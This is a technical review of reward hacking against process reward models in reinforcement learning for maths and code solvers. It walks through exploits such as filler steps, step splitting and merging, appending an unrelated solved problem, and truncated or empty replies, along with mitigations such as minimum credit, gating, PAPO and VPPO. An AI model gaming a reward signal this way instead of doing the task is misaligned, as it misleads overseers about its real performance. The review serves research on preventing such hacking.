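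The solver also still has some incentive to delay finishing. When it is ready to write its last step, which earns no step reward, it can first write an idle line that scores 0.95. The return from that line is 0.95 higher than the return from finishing immediately. The total for the whole solution doesn't change, because the step before the idle line earns 0.95 less than it otherwise would. But PPO reinforces each step according to the rewards from that step onward, so the deduction counts against the earlier step, not the idle line.

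Clipping the scores first removes most of this incentive because a good step then scores zero, the same as the last step. This may be why the combination gave the best accuracy on the most likely answer, though the differences are too small to be sure.

Wiewiora's correction would remove the distortion completely, but also any benefit. It would cancel r_k and leave only the success reward, so training would move in the same average direction as without a PRM. Delta can improve on outcome rewards only by letting the PRM's scores partly override them, and the two weights determine how much.

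### Diluting an error in an average

Averaging step rewards is a common precaution against padding. *rePIRL* (2026), for instance, averages rather than sums them while training its PRM, to reduce reward hacking. Averaging limits what padding can gain, because extra steps can't raise the average above the highest step score. But padding can still dilute a bad step, as in the algebra example.

How much this matters depends on how the PRM scores filler. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions without changing their answers, then measured how often the score rose by more than 10 percent. They used almost 4,700 solutions and five public PRMs:

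| PRM | Solutions whose score rose by more than 10% |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because RLHFlow's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness before padding. For Math-Shepherd, the inserted steps scored slightly below average, so padding lowered the typical score a little, but it also reduced the correlation between scores and correctness from 0.38 to about 0.25. A score that averages over steps can therefore become less useful for distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones even when padding doesn't raise it overall.

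Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for more damaging edits. They started with correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and searched for additions that would raise the average step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They found 44, affecting about 17 percent of the problems, and the largest increase was 0.294. Only one edit worked when the solution was scored by its lowest step score instead of the average.

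Most of the successful edits added confident-sounding verification after the wrong answer, but a control experiment ruled out persuasive language as the cause of the PRM's higher scores. Among edits with no deceptive wording, the researchers found 47 that raised the average, and all of them relied on padding with little or no content. Edits that only corrupted the working never succeeded.

After Shihab and Afrin trained the PRM further on edits that had fooled it, the share of new problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by about 0.2, compared with 0.33 before, and the researchers tested only a limited set of edits.

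Filler scores well partly because restating a true line is correct, and partly because PRMs are trained mostly on correct steps. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1 percent of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2 percent of the complete solutions are. A PRM trained on such data tends to label uncertain cases as correct.

### Splitting steps and appending solved problems

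In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of turning one PRM's judgements into a reward and found that the solver exploited them in three ways. Their PRM, a 14-billion-parameter language model, writes a short assessment of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. It learned from majority votes among another model's assessments, so training it didn't require known answers. The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem.

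The simplest reward was the final verdict alone, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The solver learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could already solve. On a question about a walker's speed, it answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then multiplied a matrix by a number and received a reward of 1. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on competition problems dropped to nearly zero. Training with an ORM that had been trained on the same data worked until about update 400 and then suddenly collapsed.

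The text given to the PRM contained two problems, and the solver controlled which one the PRM evaluated. No step scores were involved. Rahman and colleagues fixed the flaw with a format check that cancels the reward unless the solution contains exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

The second reward added the proportion of correct steps:

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × (final verdict),

where the PRM marks k of the n steps as correct. A wrong solution with three right steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the solver splits the three right steps into twelve, it earns 0.4 × 12/13 ≈ 0.37 with the same mistake and the same wrong answer.

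GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so an increase of 0.07 can have a large effect even though it is small next to the 0.6 for a favourable verdict. If all four attempts in a group are wrong, and three earn 0.30 while the fourth earns 0.37, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.5. A single right answer among three wrong ones would get the same advantage under an outcome reward. On problems too hard for any attempt to succeed, GRPO can therefore reinforce splitting steps as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem.

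The number of steps rose steadily during training. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The solver wrote 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, and reached the correct answer of 70 both times. Converting the two numbers to base 10 took two steps in the first solution and nine in the second. Splitting steps can't raise the score when every step is right, because k/n is already 1, so the solver probably learned to do it on problems where it did raise the score. Of the four rewards compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

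A related exploit appeared under *selective advantage*, a rule with no step average. It reinforces only the correct steps of above-average solutions and penalises only the incorrect steps of below-average ones. The PRM flagged few errors in very long solutions, so a long wrong solution would have received little penalty. Without an explicit penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training.

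*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) removes the gain from splitting steps by merging neighbouring steps that get the same judgement and rewarding each merged segment once. Twelve correct steps in a row then count the same as three. A solver could still raise its score by making mistakes and then fixing them, which creates extra correct segments, unless the penalty for each mistake is at least as large as the reward for correcting it.

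### Merging steps into one

Dividing the reward by the number of steps can instead lead an agent to merge steps. In the third reward that Rahman and colleagues examined, each step in a solution of K steps earns 1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it isn't. The solver learned to put its entire solution in a single step, which earned 1/1 = 1.

A fully correct solution earns a total reward of 1 regardless of how many steps it is divided into. The incentive to change the number of steps comes from the next operation, which subtracts the average reward of all the steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has four. The five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.4. After the subtraction, the single step has 0.6 and each of the four has −0.15. The algorithm then adds up the values from each step onward, which gives the first step of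 the longer solution −0.6. Training therefore discourages the longer solution because of its number of steps, even though it is correct.

The PRM still attempted to parse the single block as several steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive reward. Rahman and colleagues observed the collapse only in training without step penalties.

*ExpRL* describes a similar collapse with a different cause. Its solver separated steps with a heading mark, and the training code used the marks to decide which partial solutions to score. After training with step rewards and a length limit, many solutions had one mark or none. A related model trained without the limit still wrote solutions with varying numbers of steps, so the paper attributes the collapse to the limit rather than the step rewards.

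Length can matter even when the only reward is for the answer. Some versions of GRPO divide each attempt's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this rewards short right answers more per token than long ones, and penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Right and wrong attempts roughly balance in GRPO, so the effect there is small, but it is larger in a variant called GSPO.

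Without that division, outcome rewards do not systematically favour longer solutions. *Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO then lengthens solutions only when the right attempts in a group are longer than the wrong ones. Suppose one right attempt has 200 tokens and an advantage of 1.5, and three wrong ones each have 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. Multiplying each advantage by its attempt's length and adding the results gives 1.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 3 × 300 = −150, so the update pushes towards shorter solutions.

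### When a PRM beat the answer check

After Rahman and colleagues added the format check, training the solver with their PRM's verdicts as the reward worked better than rewarding it for matching the known answers. The solver trained on the PRM's verdicts got an average of 47.4 percent right across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for the one rewarded for matching answers. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either by 3.3 points. But the gap is nearly the same when averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at about 45.2 to 41.4 percent.

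The best-performing reward is the PRM's single final verdict, multiplied by 0 if the format is wrong, so splitting or merging steps earns nothing directly. Like DeepSeek's proof verifier, the PRM examines the steps before giving its verdict. The written assessments seem to matter, since a version that marked the steps without explaining why reached 44.1 percent, about the same as the answer check.

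It is less clear why a trained model should do better than an exact check. The model may not have rewarded right answers reached through bad reasoning. It also had twice as many parameters as the solver and was trained on the assessments of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it could pass on mathematical knowledge that a list of answers doesn't contain. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

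Step judgements did help in a different role. Selective advantage computes the advantage from the final verdict and uses the step judgements only to decide which parts of the solution that advantage should apply to, so no step scores are added to the reward. On three of the benchmarks, it reached 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the final verdict alone.

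## Reasoning that stops before the answer

Step rewards can encourage padding, but they can also make solutions shorter. A model can learn to write a sensible opening, which scores well, and leave out the calculation, where it might make a mistake. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the usual way of assigning credit in reinforcement learning, which adds up all the rewards from a given step onward.

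A nine-step attempt from a real training run illustrates the problem. The model spends the first three steps thinking about how to approach the task and the other six trying to solve it, making mistakes along the way. The process reward model (PRM), which scores steps from −1 to 1, gave the thinking steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. It gave the solution steps 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The undiscounted sum of the scores from each step onward is 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps.

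An update based on these sums makes the thinking more likely and the solution less likely. Even step 4, which scored 0.90, becomes less likely because of the mistakes after it. If the model had stopped after three steps, its total reward would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. With a faultless solution, the total would have been about 8.1 if each of the solution's six steps scored 0.9. But a model that rarely writes a faultless solution can increase its reward sooner by stopping, and once it stops attempting solutions, it can't learn to write better ones.

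The PRM's training data probably helps explain the high scores for openings. It was trained on PRM800K, with neutral steps counted as correct along with positive ones, according to its model card, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*. A step that announces a plan is hard to fault. In the card's example, a solution to a word problem answers 30 instead of 24. The opening, which announces a plan to break the problem down and repeats a number from the question, scores 0.80. The step with the first mistake scores 0.19 and the wrong answer scores 0.08. The card treats any score above zero as correct.

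### Crediting each step with the worst score

When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains the model towards the same target, the average of min(r₁, …, r_n), where r_i is the PRM's score for step i. If w is the worst step, the return from step t is

G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

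The worst step and all the steps before it receive the worst score, because the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps receive zero because they didn't affect that score, but the algorithm also subtracts a baseline calculated from other attempts at the same problem. Later steps therefore become slightly less likely if those attempts did well and slightly more likely if they did badly.

To implement this, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight:

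r\*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)].

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight. Adding up the weighted scores in the usual way then gives exactly the return above, so the rest of the training code can stay the same.

The figure in the paper uses T = 1, but the training runs used T = 0.1. The last two columns below apply the formula with T = 0.1 and the exact minimum to the same attempt:

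| Step | PRM score | Sum | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
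| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

All three versions of the minimum penalise the thinking steps, so this attempt no longer teaches the model to think and then stop. With T = 1, the largest penalty falls on step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

Multiplying the scores, another common way of ranking solutions, would not work here. In an earlier blog post on the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained that a product shrinks towards zero in long solutions and can't handle negative scores. Two bad steps scoring −0.5 each, for example, would multiply to a positive 0.25.

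The minimum also keeps the return between −1 and 1 however many steps the model writes, so padding can't raise it, but leaving out steps can't lower it either. In the attempt above, stopping after the third step would raise the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. That is more than a faultless solution would get if the PRM gave one of its harder steps 0.7. If the rewards were summed instead, a model that could solve the problem would have a strong reason to continue. The minimum therefore improves what the model learns from flawed attempts, but it can also give a very short reply the highest return, which suggests it would delay the problem rather than remove it.

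### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. They compared three rewards: PRM scores alone, a check of the answer alone, and PRM scores plus an answer check on a random tenth of the problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, using the minimum wherever there was a PRM:

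| Starting model | Untrained | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and a tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed credit, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the known answers. By step 80 the model's average score was about 30, well below where it had started. When credit was based on the minimum and only PRM scores were used, training was stable for more than 200 steps. Then, around step 270, the PRM reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. They report the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3 was measured before the fall. The run with a tenth of the known answers stayed stable for all 500 steps.

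PRM rewards also made learning faster. On MATH problems, models trained with them needed about 30 percent as many training steps to match the accuracy of models trained with the answer check.

The combined reward's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two rewards scored 60.0. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the difference is nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged about 46 and the others just over 45. It also came first on the other two models, by 2 to 3 points over the next-best reward, so its advantage may be real but smaller than the Qwen2.5-Math-7B result suggests.

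### Three exploits and a separate collapse

Cheng and colleagues found three ways a solver gained reward without solving problems. Summing the rewards for each step encourages the first, which is to reason about a problem without ever solving it. When asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, one model wrote seven titled steps that suggested useful identities. The last step was to combine the results into a final value, but the model never calculated anything.

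A model can also write the whole reply as one long step. This happened when Cheng and colleagues subtracted, at every step, the average step reward of the other attempts, so that solutions with more steps lost more. Rahman and colleagues' solver merged its steps for a similar reason.

The PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the solver stopped leaving blank lines. In one such reply, it had to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners inconsistently and answered √545 (about 23.3) instead of 30. The fix was to calculate the baseline per token and divide by the maximum allowed length, which doesn't depend on how many steps the solver writes.

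The third exploit is to write nothing useful, just "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply. This eventually happened when training used the minimum and relied only on the PRM. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the PRM scoring each step from the problem and the text so far, which don't show that the reply is about to end. They propose adding known answers or using a PRM that writes out its assessment. But a PRM that writes assessments can be exploited too, as Rahman and colleagues found when their solver appended unrelated solved problems.

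Using the minimum step score probably contributes too, since a reply with almost no content gives the PRM almost nothing to mark down. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the lowest step score from a different PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 2024 AIME problems that were far too hard for the model. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the model's entire reply was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and the model lost nothing by stopping there because it could hardly solve any of the problems anyway.

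Cheng and colleagues also describe a collapse that started with the answer check, while they were training Qwen2.5-7B on the combined reward with the PRM's part doubled. Long, repetitive attempts had appeared earlier but did no harm, because their answers were wrong. At step 361, some of them began to pass the check. By step 365, after five updates, both reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. The collapse shows that even correct answers can reinforce behaviour that ruins a model, though it wasn't a case of decoupling, because the reward fell too.

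The researchers tried withholding the answer reward from attempts that a text-matching rule flagged as repetitive. The model then repeated itself in slightly different words, which the rule missed, and training still collapsed.

### Collapse without summation

Summed credit clearly sped up the collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and they call it the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, but other experiments have produced similar failures without it. In the trailer-editing experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's step reward only with the rewards other attempts received at the same turn. They didn't add the rewards from later turns, yet the agent still learned to keep inspecting footage and often ran out of budget before finishing. A constant step reward lowered scores on the three shorter kinds of task but raised them from 0.201 to 0.239 on the longest, which involved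 adding sound and transitions.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, again without adding the scores of later steps. Its replies became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. They hypothesise that below-average scores early in a reply make its whole opening less likely, and that a good score later can't make up for this. For example, ten early tokens with an advantage of −0.2 each have a combined weight of −2, which outweighs a later token with an advantage of 1. This hypothesis can't explain the nine-step attempt above, where the opening scored very well, but it may explain collapses where openings score badly.

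They also object that taking the minimum discards information, especially about good steps. This seems to have made little difference in their own tests. Their method, which keeps all the scores and adds an outcome term, reached 72.0 percent on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.4 for PURE and 69.8 for GRPO.

### Are a few known answers enough?

Cheng and colleagues concluded that including known answers for about a tenth of the problems was a practical way to reduce reward hacking. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested this with PURE's code, the same three starting models and three random seeds per setting. They mainly wanted to know whether a PRM could learn without human labels or known answers.

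To train such a PRM, they gave a general 14-billion-parameter language model several solutions at once, with each step marked correct up to a proposed first mistake. They measured the probability the model assigned to those marks, and trained the PRM to propose mistakes that raised it. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same language model on the same PRM800K solutions, using the human labels.

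All three solvers hacked the supervised PRM's reward, even when a tenth of the data had known answers. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the hacking started earlier with the known answers than without them. The solvers ended up writing empty or very short replies, some only a line break, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

The unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. Both mathematics models completed all 532 training steps without signs of hacking, even with no known answers. The smaller one averaged 47.3 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2 when trained on the answer check alone. But the unsupervised PRM was less accurate than PURE's PRM, averaging about 48 compared with 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution.

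It did fail on the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, both with and without known answers. In the run without them, the solver began stopping after a correct first step at about 100 training steps. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it gave the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and ended the reply. The PRM scored this reply 0.99, although it contained neither the values of n nor their sum, 7.

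Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The empty replies disappeared. This suggests that the labels, more than the training method, determined how the solver exploited the PRM. The solver now wrote its complete solution as a single step. The researchers put this in the same category as stopping after one step, but in their example of a single-step solution, the solver reached the right answer.

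Several differences between the two studies could explain why known answers helped in one and not the other:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Gadetsky and colleagues, supervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the PRM | 7 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics | 14 billion parameters, general |
| How it learned | Training all its weights | Training small added components |
| Learning rate, PRM only | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
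| Learning rate, PRM and answers | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest reply, mathematics models | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

The learning rate may have contributed to the faster collapse with the PRM alone, which took fewer than 50 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of about 270. It can't explain the disagreement over known answers, because both studies used the same rate in those experiments. Chance is also unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Gadetsky and colleagues saw hacking on all three solvers.

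The PRMs themselves seem the most likely explanation. If a random tenth of the problems have known answers, training roughly maximises

(average lowest step score) + 0.1 × (chance of a right answer).

A solver that gets 70 percent of problems right therefore loses only 0.07 on average by not answering. If the PRM gives an empty reply 0.65, it must give real attempts more than 0.58 on average for them to be worth making. If every answer were known, that threshold would fall to −0.05. Knowing a tenth of the answers can therefore be enough to discourage empty replies if the PRM overrates them only slightly, but not if it overrates them by a lot. The long delay before hacking in Cheng and colleagues' runs suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had less to gain from empty replies under their PRM, or that it rarely tried them.

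Cheng and colleagues' own records also show that the share of known answers matters. Under summed credit, training collapsed even with a tenth of the answers known, but *Logs of PURE* reports that it was stable when all 8,000 were known. The resulting model averaged 51.2, about the same as the 50.9 for the minimum with all the answers. With fewer known answers, the minimum averaged 53.3 with 800 and 48.3 with 80. Without AMC23, its averages are about 46 with 8,000 or 800 answers and 44 with 80, so there is little evidence that 800 answers work better than 8,000. Training the same solvers with each study's PRM, while varying the share of known answers, would show how much protection a given share provides.

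## Making step rewards depend on the final result

When training adds step rewards to an outcome reward, a wrong attempt with enough steps that look good can earn more total reward than a correct one. *Outcome gating* prevents this by giving step rewards only if the final answer is correct.

Suppose a solver makes four attempts at a problem and gets two right. A right answer earns 1 and each step earns its score. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages under three ways of combining these rewards:

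| Attempt | Answer | Step scores | Plain sum | Gated | Compared among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| B | Right | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| C | Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.78 | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| D | Wrong | 0.4, 0.2 | −1.42 | −0.85 | −0.87 |

With a plain sum, C ranks first because its steps add up to 3.0, while A earns 2.8 in total. Gating removes C's step rewards and puts A first, then B. The last column starts from the ordinary advantages, 0.87 for right answers and −0.87 for wrong ones. Comparing the step totals of A and B only with each other then adds 0.71 to A and subtracts 0.71 from B.

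### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Posterior-GRPO*, applied gating to a model that writes out its reasoning and then a program. The model earns 1 for the right format. If the program passes every test, the model earns another 1, plus a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning. The reward model that gives this score learned from pairs of explanations, which a larger language model produced by improving or damaging a piece of reasoning.

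Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4 percent on coding benchmarks before training. Rewarding only format and passing tests raised this to 54.9 percent, and adding the gated reasoning score raised it to 58.5 percent. Without the gate, the reasoning score nearly reached its maximum within 50 training steps while benchmark performance stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate.

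Gating limits decoupling but doesn't rule it out. Let P be the share of programs that pass and q the average reasoning score among them. Leaving out the format reward, the average reward is P(1 + q). A solver that goes from P = 0.6 and q = 0.2 to P = 0.45 and q = 0.8 raises its reward from 0.72 to 0.81, even though it succeeds less often. But since q can't exceed 1, the average reward can't rise if P falls below half its starting value. Without the gate, q is averaged over all programs and the reward is P + q, so a solver could raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 by going from P = 0.6 and q = 0.2 to P = 0 and q = 1.

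Within the gate, the step rewards depend entirely on the scorer, and this one was weak. It picked the better reasoning in 62.6 percent of 219 hand-checked pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Comparing right answers with one another

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, use the rule in the last column of the table. Their process score is a single mark for the whole solution, not a sum over steps. A 20-billion-parameter language model reads the problem, a reference solution and the attempt. It gives 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a fatal flaw. The advantage of attempt i is

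A_i = (o_i − mean of o)/(std of o) + (q_i − mean of q)/(std of q),

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the mark. The first mean and standard deviation cover the whole group and the second cover only the right answers. Wrong attempts get no second term, so good-looking reasoning can't help them.

The comparison with simpler rewards used Qwen2.5-7B, eight attempts per problem and a set of olympiad problems:

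| Training reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answer only | 46.3% |
| Process mark only | 44.0% |
| Right answer × process mark | 46.7% |
| Both terms, each normalised over the whole group | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

Training collapsed when the process mark was the only reward. Solutions grew longer from training step 300, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps as the reward neared its maximum. On one hard number theory problem, all three sampled solutions began properly and then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. Rahman and colleagues' solver had learned much the same behaviour.

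With training on right answers, accuracy slipped from its peak to 43.0 percent by step 1090 but didn't collapse. By then, 69 percent of attempts had an advantage of zero, mostly because the solver got every attempt at the same problem right. PAPO kept that share at about 44 percent because it can still rank right answers by their reasoning.

Multiplying the two rewards is also a form of gating, but it added only 0.4 points. Tan and colleagues explain that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong dominates the single normalisation. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, with marks of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Multiplication gives the three better solutions an advantage of 1.14 and the weaker one 0.13. PAPO gives them 1.44 and −0.56, so the gap is twice as large and training discourages the weaker solution.

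When every answer in a group is right, multiplication and PAPO are identical by the paper's formulas, because PAPO's outcome term is zero and both methods normalise the same marks. The paper's other explanation, that multiplication gives almost no signal when every answer is right and the marks are similar, therefore can't account for the difference between the methods, which must come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

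In large groups, PAPO's stronger signal can give a right answer a lower advantage than a wrong one. This can't happen with eight attempts. But if eight of 16 attempts are right, and seven of those get perfect marks while the other gets 0.5, the one with 0.5 would have an advantage of −1.51, compared with −0.97 for the wrong answers. Training would then discourage a right answer with a small gap more strongly than a wrong one.

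Two checks suggest that the marks carry real information. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers, accuracy peaked at about 42 percent and later fell below 39. When they rewarded longer right answers instead, accuracy reached 47.0 percent and fell back to 40.5. The marks also agreed with human judgements on 94.6 percent of 332 right answers. Still, the judge gave full marks to 11 of the 94 solutions that people found flawed. Those solutions came from the untrained model, and a solver trained for a thousand updates to earn high marks may produce more flawed solutions that receive full marks.

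PAPO's process term also needs at least two correct answers to compare. A solver that succeeds once in ten tries gets two or more correct in only 19 percent of groups of eight attempts. PAPO therefore helps most on problems the solver can already do, although step rewards were originally meant for problems where success is rare. If every attempt fails, PAPO and simple gating give no more signal than plain GRPO.

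### Keeping the good start of a failed attempt

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, address that case with a method called VPPO. It uses a PRM only on wrong attempts and only to find the first mistake, which it takes to be the first step scoring below 0.8. The return for each token is

- 1 anywhere in a right attempt,
- α before the first mistake in a wrong attempt,
- 0 from the first mistake onward.

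They set α to 0.5 and subtract the group's average return, without dividing by the standard deviation.

In the example above, C's first mistake is its fourth step and D's is its first. If all steps are equally long, C's average reward is 0.375 and the group's is 0.59. Subtracting the group average gives C's first three steps −0.09 and its last step −0.59, so most of the penalty falls on the mistake. If all four attempts had failed, one like C and three like D, C's good steps would get 0.41 and everything else −0.09, whereas plain GRPO would provide no training signal for that group.

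The rule blocks two of the earlier exploits. Extra correct steps don't add to the return, which is never more than 0.5 for a wrong attempt. A reply that stops after a correct opening gets no reward, because VPPO gives none to a wrong attempt in which the PRM finds no mistake.

It can still give a higher reward to a solver that succeeds less often. A solver that always wrote a sound opening followed by an obvious mistake would earn 0.5 for the opening, while one that succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise goes wrong in its first step would average 0.4. A larger α strengthens this incentive, which may be why average accuracy was about 35.4 percent with α between 0.3 and 0.7 but 33.0 percent with α at 0.9.

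The solvers found another exploit. When training rewarded everything before the first mistake, they split their work into many tiny steps, so that less correct text fell in the same step as the error. On one algebra problem, a solver trained this way wrote 26 steps when four would have been enough. To counter this, Liu and colleagues withhold the reward from the last part of the correct text before the mistake, over a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that they chose this length because it worked best and that the step-splitting needs a more principled solution.

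These are the average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by std | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is 1.0 to 1.5 points. Before the repair, VPPO reached 34.4 on the first model. A reward that mixed the average step score with the outcome reached 31.8, which was lower than GRPO's score.

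The PRM found the exact first mistake in 63.2 percent of wrong solutions on ProcessBench. It stopped too early in 25.0 percent, too late in 7.3 percent and found nothing in the rest. Stopping too late is the worst of these errors because it rewards a mistake, while stopping early only penalises some good steps that GRPO would have penalised anyway.

The evidence that good openings are worth saving is weaker than it looks. On eight of 30 competition problems, all 32 complete attempts failed, but at least one continuation from the correct opening of a failed attempt succeeded. But the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each opening, which could mean about 1,000 per problem. Even if the openings didn't help, a solver with a 0.3 percent chance of success per try would have a 91 percent chance of failing all 32 attempts and a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

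They also prove that on a simple tree of H two-way choices with one correct path, outcome rewards need on the order of 2^H/H attempts, while prefix rewards need a number roughly proportional to H. The proof assumes that the scorer recognises steps on the path to the answer. A real PRM instead recognises steps that contain no errors, and a solution can begin with such steps without leading to the answer.

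For programs, running the code can replace the PRM. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that runs a failed program alongside a reference solution and finds where the two first behave differently. The method penalises only the code responsible and ignores what follows. It raised accuracy over GRPO by 3.1 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on another, but training took 18 percent longer.

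### Rewards from the estimated chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the link to the outcome into the reward model. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates for each step t the probability h_t that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at that step, given that it hasn't done so before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still on track after t steps is

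p_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t).

At the last step T, p_T is the estimated chance that the answer is right. Each step earns

r_t = log(1 − h_t) = log p_t − log p_(t−1),

so the rewards add up to log p_T. If a three-step solution has h values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5, then p_T is 0.43. The rewards are −0.11, −0.05 and −0.69, and the last step takes most of the blame. No step can earn more than zero, so padding can't raise the total.

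The reward model learns from finished solutions whose answers are known to be right or wrong, with the first irrecoverable step marked in the wrong ones. These marks raised its accuracy in picking the best of 128 solutions from 38.2 percent without them to 47.6 percent with a tenth of them and 56.6 percent with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log p_t as the potential, and cite the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy. The theorem doesn't cover this design because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of an attempt, and here the final potential, log p_T, is the whole return. Setting it to zero would give every attempt the same return. A solver trained without answer checks therefore maximises a learned estimate of success, much as it would if trained on an ORM.

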